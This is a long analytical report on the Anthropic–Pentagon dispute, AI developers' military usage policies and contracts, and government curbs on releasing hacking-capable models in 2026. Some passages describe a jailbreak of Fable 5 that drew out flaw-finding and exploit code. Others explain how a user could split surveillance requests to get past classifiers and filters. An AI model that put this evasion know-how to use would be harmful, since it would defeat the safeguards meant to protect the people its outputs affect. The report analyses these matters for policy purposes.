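Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law too broadly. Because it follows verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she argued that it should have a similar meaning and cover only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. Under her reading, a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions it has disclosed would fall outside the law, even if the government dislikes them.

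She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026).

### Can both rulings be right?

Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the 2018 law is worded more broadly than the other. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile, since Hegseth made both determinations on the same day and relied on Michael's memo for both.

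Timing does not settle which court was right, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. The ultimatum two days earlier is better evidence, and it supports the majority, because Hegseth made the designation depend on whether Anthropic signed. But the contract dispute doesn't explain why he and Trump tried to punish the company far beyond military purchasing. The most likely explanation is that the refusal caused the break and Anthropic's public criticism made the response harsher. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, so the contract term may have seemed a sufficient reason for it.

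### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's best argument is that military policy should be democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can limit what the armed forces do, but neither can replace Amodei. If every supplier could veto lawful uses, military policy would depend on the opinions of a few companies, and a commander might learn of a veto in the middle of an operation. Michael's account of the December meeting is the most worrying example, because an officer under missile attack could not wait for a company to answer the phone. But Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had asked for a role in operational decisions.

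Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. An armed force does need to know in advance what its tools will do. A clearly written restriction can help with that, but planning is harder when the supplier might interpret the restriction unexpectedly or train new refusals into the next version.

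Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is different from commanding the army. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions when it began using Claude. It had other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to one. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules. Anthropic was also warning that its product was unsafe for one of the two restricted uses, which a customer would normally want to know.

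Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. They disagree about what the Pentagon may do beyond ending its own contracts.

The Pentagon's strongest reason for doing more is that subcontractors can still bring Claude into its systems. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not raised this problem and that ordinary rules already limit subcontracts with excluded suppliers. Those rules exempt off-the-shelf products, so they might leave a gap. But the Pentagon could probably close it by listing acceptable models in each new contract, without calling an American company a security threat. Anthropic therefore has the better argument about whether the designation was necessary, although the government has the better argument about who decides what the military does.

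### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even if they have no bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required and justified the urgency in a single sentence.
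- An American company received less protection than the courts give to alleged foreign terrorist organisations.
- The majority overlooked Hegseth's own words about Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology.

The third argument is strong. The D.C. Circuit has required the government to show a particular need for haste before it labels an organisation a security risk without warning, but the Pentagon left Claude on its systems for months after the designation.

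The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the divided panel and a conflicting ruling in California also make a rehearing more likely. The exclusion stands until the court acts, after which the losing side could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

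### What the majority's rule means for other developers

Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, sells its model to the Navy. If Larch secretly trains the model to give false information about targets, all three judges would call Larch a supply-chain risk. If Larch instead tells the Navy that the model will refuse to choose targets, and trains it to refuse, Henderson would not call Larch a supply-chain risk, but the majority still would, because Larch has shaped the product in a way that denies the Navy a function.

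In a third version of the example, Larch writes the restriction into its contract but does not train it into the model. Anthropic did something close to this with its two disputed limits, and the majority's reasoning applies less well to this version. But the difference gives a developer little protection, because every developer trains its own models and could add a refusal to the next version. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

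The rule could therefore apply to a developer whose models refuse lawful requests, even if it has accepted an any-lawful-use term, as several of Anthropic's rivals have in some form. An agency head would have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. A developer could also argue that its case was different if its models had never refused a government user and it had never questioned an operation. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break without looking much into alternatives, so these conditions may not restrain a determined secretary much.

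The rule also makes refusal more expensive, because a large developer loses little when it loses a military contract but could lose far more if companies that work for the military stopped buying from it. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Knowing this, other developers may give up restrictions they would otherwise have kept, so the Pentagon may never need to designate another company.

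Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from technology trade associations and one from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Congress could remove that fear, and in July a defence bill included language to stop officials from designating an American company for declining contract terms. That language would help Anthropic only if the final text also covered the 2018 law, because the designation under that law is still in force.

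## How have usage rules changed as developers sold to armed forces?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in 2026 because it would not drop two restrictions. Other developers had started dropping their own restrictions in 2024, before the Pentagon made its first large awards for frontier models in 2025.

The order of events is only a rough guide to why developers changed their usage rules. A company may loosen its rules to win a customer, so a change made before a contract can still be a response to that customer. The company's stated reason, or a request from the customer, is better evidence.

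### Published policies before and after military sales

| Date | Developer | Change to its published rules | Nearest known military or intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed "military and warfare" from its banned uses | Already working with a Pentagon research agency; Pentagon award 17 months later |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Offered Claude to US intelligence agencies in the same announcement |
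| November 2024 | Meta | Let US national security agencies and their contractors use its Llama models | Not among the Pentagon's 2025 awards or its May 2026 agreements |
| February 2025 | Google | Removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Already selling cloud services to the Pentagon; AI award five months later |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | xAI | Kept the same wording on weapons | Pentagon award in July 2025; classified deal in February 2026 |

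Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy listed "military and warfare" among the activities it banned for their high risk of physical harm, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new version dropped those words but still told users not to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI first said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer. Verdict reported that OpenAI then also gave military work as a reason, saying it was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools and that the old policy might not have allowed this.

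OpenAI's public rules stopped loosening as its military business grew. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect four months after its Pentagon award. They ban the development, procurement or use of weapons, "including conventional weapons", which is more explicit than the 2024 text. OpenAI could adopt a strict public rule because it negotiates separate terms with the Pentagon.

Google's old pledge, in its *AI Principles*, was broader and ruled out weapons, any other technology made or used mainly to cause or "directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". On 4 February 2025 the company replaced its list of banned applications with a promise to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights. It explained in *Responsible AI* that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments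 should work together to support national security.

This explanation is consistent with Google wanting defence work, and the Pentagon award followed in July. But Google had held a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract since 2022, while the pledge was in force, so it could make some military sales without dropping the pledge. The timing also fits a change of government. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the new principles appeared weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

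Meta is a useful comparison because it had less to sell. It had banned military use of Llama, as Fortune reported, then made an exception for US agencies and contractors. The exception brought Meta little direct revenue because anyone can download Llama's weights for free. Days before Meta announced the exception, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta therefore had a political reason to show that its models also helped the United States. It may have hoped for defence contracts later, but the order of events is weak evidence of that.

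xAI's rules changed little because they had never banned military work. Both xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) and the version in force since August 2026, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which uses the business's new name, ban biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Neither mentions conventional weapons, though both forbid "critically" harming human life and destroying property. Taken literally, those two bans would rule out most combat. Since xAI has sold Grok to the Pentagon under both versions, they are a poor guide to what it lets the military do.

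### Anthropic's exceptions, and its ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic was the most open about adapting its rules to a government customer. When it offered Claude to US intelligence agencies in 2024, it announced "contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for carefully selected agencies. The exceptions allowed them to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

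A later version, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, added domestic surveillance to the uses that remained prohibited. It was still online in December 2025, but by January 2026 Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations, so the public page seems not to have been updated to match the contract.

Of these cases, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon provide the strongest evidence that a government customer changed a developer's rules, because the company gave up most of its remaining restrictions after the Pentagon asked it to.

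Anthropic also added a restriction that suited the government. In September 2025 it barred companies from using Claude if they were more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude, even if the companies operated elsewhere. Amodei later said this cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. In its report on the Pentagon dispute, AI Spectrum India linked the restriction to Anthropic's support for US defence goals.

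The ban came two months after Anthropic's Pentagon award and matched the US government's policy of keeping advanced AI from China. But there is no sign that the Pentagon asked for it, and Anthropic had argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China long before then. The company also had a commercial motive, because Chinese developers could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The ban shows that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue for a restriction the government liked, as well as for two that it disliked.

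### What OpenAI, Google and SpaceX accepted in 2026

Within four months of Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" terms, three of Anthropic's rivals had accepted some form of them.

| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought personal data | "Not intended" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No public limit |
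| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended" for them without appropriate human oversight | No public limit |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps control | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not disclosed |
| Source of the wording | OpenAI's own publication | Press reports of the contract | Officials and press reports |

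xAI moved first. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that it had accepted the standard at every level of classification. An official also told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three developers. By 23 February xAI had signed an agreement for classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). This was four days before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, so the exclusion can't have caused xAI's decision, though the threat of it was already public.

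SpaceX, xAI's new owner, was one of the eight companies in the classified agreements of 1 May. The War Department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". Neither side has published the contract, so it may contain undisclosed limits.

OpenAI reached its deal on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The next day the company published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines", which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

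OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than the red lines. It bars a model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Warren points out that no US law prohibits autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander could decide that the appropriate level is quite low.

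OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. The published text supports this for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. But it identifies the main surveillance laws only by the years Congress passed them, 1947 and 1978, and Congress has amended both since. It gives no date for the executive order on intelligence, and elsewhere refers only to "applicable law". The Pentagon could argue that these references mean whatever the law is at the time.

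On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment in which the Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans, and accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. It therefore accepted an explicit limit on surveillance in its dealings with OpenAI within days of excluding Anthropic. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any other company terms that he had not offered Anthropic.

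Documents obtained by The Intercept show that the Pentagon also wanted to change how OpenAI's model behaved. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the Pentagon had removed it, so even by OpenAI's account the Pentagon had asked for such a model. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

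Google signed a contract on 27 April allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Next Web reported that the contract describes the model as "not intended for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons unless people exercise appropriate oversight, and adds that it "should not be used for" either without such oversight. Another clause denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions about operations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Decoder that "should not be used for" has no legal weight, because ignoring it would not breach the contract.

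Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The two companies claim nearly the same red lines on surveillance and weapons, but Google has much less power to enforce them.

### Three kinds of limit, tested on one example

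A developer can limit military use in three ways. It can accept any lawful use and rely on the government to follow existing law. It can write a specific restriction into the contract. Or it can build a limit into the technology by training a model to refuse, filtering requests or controlling the computers that run the model.

Suppose a data broker sells an Army command a year of location records for a million phones in the United States. The command wants an AI model to pick out phones that are often at a rival country's consulates and profile each owner. The command is looking for foreign agents, but most of the people profiled will be Americans, such as students and visa applicants.

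Existing law would probably not stop the Pentagon from analysing commercial data about Americans at scale. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. An OpenAI official claimed in March that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse such data at scale. The Intercept (2026) called this claim false, at least by the Pentagon's own understanding of the law, and cited a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

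The surveillance language OpenAI published on 28 February would not have helped much. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Army command has such a purpose, and it could cite its internal rules as constraints. A promise to follow the law gives the developer a reason to end the contract if the government breaks the law, but it adds no protection where the law allows the use.

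**A specific contract term** gives more protection. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March explicitly covers bought data, so it would clearly forbid the command from deliberately profiling Americans. The command might answer that its targets were foreign agents and that it tracked Americans only incidentally. It might also argue that records without names are not "personal or identifiable information", a phrase the published text does not define. Records that place a phone at the same house every night are easy to link to a person, but the two sides could disagree about whether the contract covers them.

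The ban on use by intelligence agencies would not rule out the analysis of commercial data either. Ordinary military commands can do such analysis, and the legal line between military and intelligence work is blurred, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Google's wording would restrict the command less. An officer's review of the profiles could count as "appropriate human oversight", and even a clear case of mass surveillance might not breach the contract. Anthropic's rejected restriction was stricter because it would have barred mass surveillance of Americans even where the law allowed it. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and would probably not have known about the analysis.

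A technical limit could stop the analysis before anyone argued about the contract. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety system, which includes classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs or outputs for banned uses. A classifier might block a request to profile everyone who visited a consulate. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers who work with the military might also notice what the command was doing.

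The command could get round these checks by splitting up the work. It might replace the phone numbers with codes and ask the model to group similar patterns of movement, without mentioning people or consulates. Or it could ask for a general program to analyse location records, then run that program on its own computers. Each request would look harmless. A classifier strict enough to block them would also block ordinary work, such as planning delivery routes, and the Pentagon would have good reason to complain.

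Cloud-only hosting is a better safeguard against some weapons than against surveillance. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's refusal to put models on devices rules out their use in such a drone. A drone with a working link could still receive a target from a model in the cloud, so OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and the contract to prevent this.

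Technical limits also last only as long as the developer controls them. Google's terms let the government ask for changes to the filters. OpenAI's published terms do not, but the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the contract, so outsiders can't check how much OpenAI's staff can see. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it is still waiting for the documents on their classified deals, which may contain one.

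OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is plausible for technical control, but Anthropic's two written restrictions were stronger because they did not depend on what the law or Pentagon policy required. The safest arrangement would combine a firm restriction with enough technical access to detect a breach, and no developer is known to have obtained both.

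### Did staff protests change any terms?

Google's staff once had a large effect on its military work. In 2018 employees protested against its part in Project Maven, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and became wary of defence work in general, according to Fortune (2026). The protest also led Google to publish its pledge on weapons that year, and the pledge lasted until 2025.

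In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work on the day of the letter and confirmed it the next day. The letter is not known to have changed any of the deal's terms. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply classified networks, so managers could argue that refusing would lose Google the business without keeping AI out of military operations.

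Google did turn down one military project that year, withdrawing in February from the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarised. The letter came two months later, so it did not cause the withdrawal. Earlier objections from staff may have influenced the review, but the reports don't establish that. The decision shows that Google can still refuse a project after dropping a general ban.

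OpenAI's amendment of 2 March is the only known case in 2026 of a developer tightening its military terms after criticism. Sam Altman had admitted that the original deal was "definitely rushed", and critics had asked whether it allowed the Pentagon to analyse data it had bought, a question the new text addressed directly. Outside criticism, pressure from employees and OpenAI's wish to look no weaker than Anthropic could all have contributed, but no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

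Even after Google employees' successful protest against Maven in 2018, the Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers.

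## How do customers, rivals and governments affect which models are released?

In 2026, arguments over releasing models were bigger than those over usage policies, because several new models were unusually good at breaking into computers. Anthropic chose to withhold one in April. In June the US government cut off access to two more just after their launch, then asked OpenAI to limit its next model before launch. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of discoveries their models had made.

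### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access.

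Anthropic's stated reason was that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models. It also wanted time to build safeguards so it could eventually sell models of this class to everyone.

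By holding Mythos back, Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model. It also offered partners up to $100 million of free usage, although this was less than one day of its revenue in May. After the free usage, it charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that the model produced. These prices were 2.5 times what Anthropic later charged for Fable, its version for the public.

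### Was hacking risk the real reason?

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power or wanted publicity. Officials might also have asked for the limits.

The research group Epoch AI tested Anthropic's explanation against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, both of which an attacker needs to do. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to crash or take control of a program.

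Mythos was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a single score. Mythos reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Claims that the two models were equal relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

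The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones. When Mythos searched curl, a heavily checked code library, it found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

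Anthropic's claim of a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws went somewhat beyond the public evidence. Its caution was still reasonable, because many systems have known flaws that nobody has fixed, and a model that exploits them well is dangerous even if it finds no new ones.

Scarce computing power may have played a part. The Bloomberg columnist Lee (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic's reliability problems had added to this suspicion, though the company said its motive was purely safety. Some officials, including the White House adviser David Sacks, also believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint," in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

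However, Anthropic's choice of whom to restrict fits a worry about misuse much better than a shortage of computing power. In June it released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 with fewer. They should need similar computing power, yet Anthropic sold Fable to everyone and kept Mythos for vetted partners. It did the same with the next versions in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Anthropic also rationed Fable to some extent. For a week in July, most subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it, and after that week they had to pay for what they used.

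OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured the publicity explanation for Anthropic's restriction on Mythos and accused the company of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but he was also a competitor. In September OpenAI announced that its own Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for hacking ability and that it would at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Because Altman's own company later imposed a similar restriction, it's hard to dismiss Anthropic's as a stunt, although Anthropic certainly gained attention from Mythos.

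Officials affected how quickly Anthropic expanded access to Mythos more than they affected its original decision to limit access. Anthropic had discussed Mythos with them before the announcement, but there is no public evidence that they asked for the first limits. In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The White House objection therefore seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month without making it smaller.

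### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable used classifiers to spot risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. It passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

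On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing such abilities to everyone would require "highly robust safeguards" that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". A week later it released Fable with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. The earlier post may have been out of date, since in the month before launch Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the problem. But it also had commercial reasons to hurry. It had sent regulators its draft prospectus on 1 June, and it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

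On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone.

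The order gave no detailed reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it came after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The researchers used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

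Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed no unusual capabilities. It tested older and weaker models, including some from other developers, and reported that several could find the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable did little to stop hackers. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but others can check the claim fairly easily because many of the models it tested were on sale.

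Export controls were also a poor fit for the reported problem. American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones could, yet Americans would have kept their access under the order if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. The order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Officials may have chosen the power that worked fastest, or they may have had undisclosed concerns about foreign access.

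*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 companies and some agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted customers' routine coding work more often.

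The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set out what Anthropic had agreed to in a letter that Reuters saw, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic's own account added these commitments:

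- It would give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response.
- It would assign staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It would help to write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The mention of future models matters most, because it gave officials a continuing role in Anthropic's releases. Neither account describes a formal government veto. But Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic is unlikely to ignore an official who talks of approval when its best model has just been offline for 19 days.

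Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials could use an agreed score to decide when a jailbreak justifies shutting off a model, though developers that write the scale may be tempted to make it lenient.

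### Did officials treat developers alike?

The order raised suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* called it understandable to worry that officials could use export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect the public. Officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model in the same month.

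| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Binding export control, three days after launch | Request, before launch |
| Known concern | A way round Fable's safeguards | Security, while officials built a testing system |
| Access at the strictest point | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Access on 26 June | More than 100 organisations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 approved companies |
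| End of the main restriction | 30 June, after 18 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that Altman told staff officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". He wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

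Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July after what it described as a green light from the government. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that the talks involved Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

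The restrictions lasted for similar periods, but officials treated Anthropic more harshly. They gave it a binding order that took effect immediately and came without a detailed explanation, and it had to withdraw a product that people were already using. OpenAI received a request that it could plan around. The treatment differed partly because officials learned of the problem with Fable after its launch, when they could no longer ask for a limited release. But they could still have asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards before ordering it to withdraw the model.

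Other evidence suggests there was no campaign to punish Anthropic. Agencies had been asking for Mythos since April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), and the White House was drafting guidance to help them get round the Pentagon's exclusion. On 26 June, officials were letting about five times as many organisations use Mythos 5 as GPT-5.6. The best reading is that the government worried about both developers' models and was improvising its procedure. Hostility towards Anthropic may have made the first response harsher, but the public record can't show how much.

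Google, SpaceX and Meta had faced no such request before OpenAI did. That could be favouritism, or it could reflect their models' abilities, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had caused most of the alarm. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department agreed in May with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to test powerful models. A better test of equal treatment would be how officials respond when one of those companies wants to release a model with hacking abilities like Mythos's.

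After the episode, Anthropic argued that the rules should be written into "strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. That would protect the public from a careless competitor and protect Anthropic from another surprise order. It would also give officials less freedom to favour a company they like.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first, and their joint statement describes "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with it (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable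 models.

The stated reason is that defenders need time. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it only once a fix exists. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations can't fix them in the usual way and must switch to different algorithms. Many had expected the switch to take years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own in the first half of 2027. They report no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer US standards, which rely on different mathematics.

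Anthropic had been more open with less dangerous findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data private. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company also published a theoretical attack on some newer cryptography, which independent experts did not consider practical. Anthropic therefore seems to withhold findings only when they might put people's data at risk. This is a sensible rule, and the company could have reached it without the government.

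The companies' commercial interests in this case were mixed. News of a model's advance in cryptography impresses investors and customers, and Anthropic's shares reached a record the day before the statement. But the companies gave up the credit that full publication would bring. An attack using their methods would also have harmed their customers and probably led to much stricter regulation. The companies also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

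The government had a larger role in deciding how to warn people. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged a faster switch to newer cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that another official statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat", and that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. The developers' statement three days later was part of a coordinated effort to calm people. Outsiders can't check the developers' assurances without knowing the algorithms, but they don't have to rely on the companies alone. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

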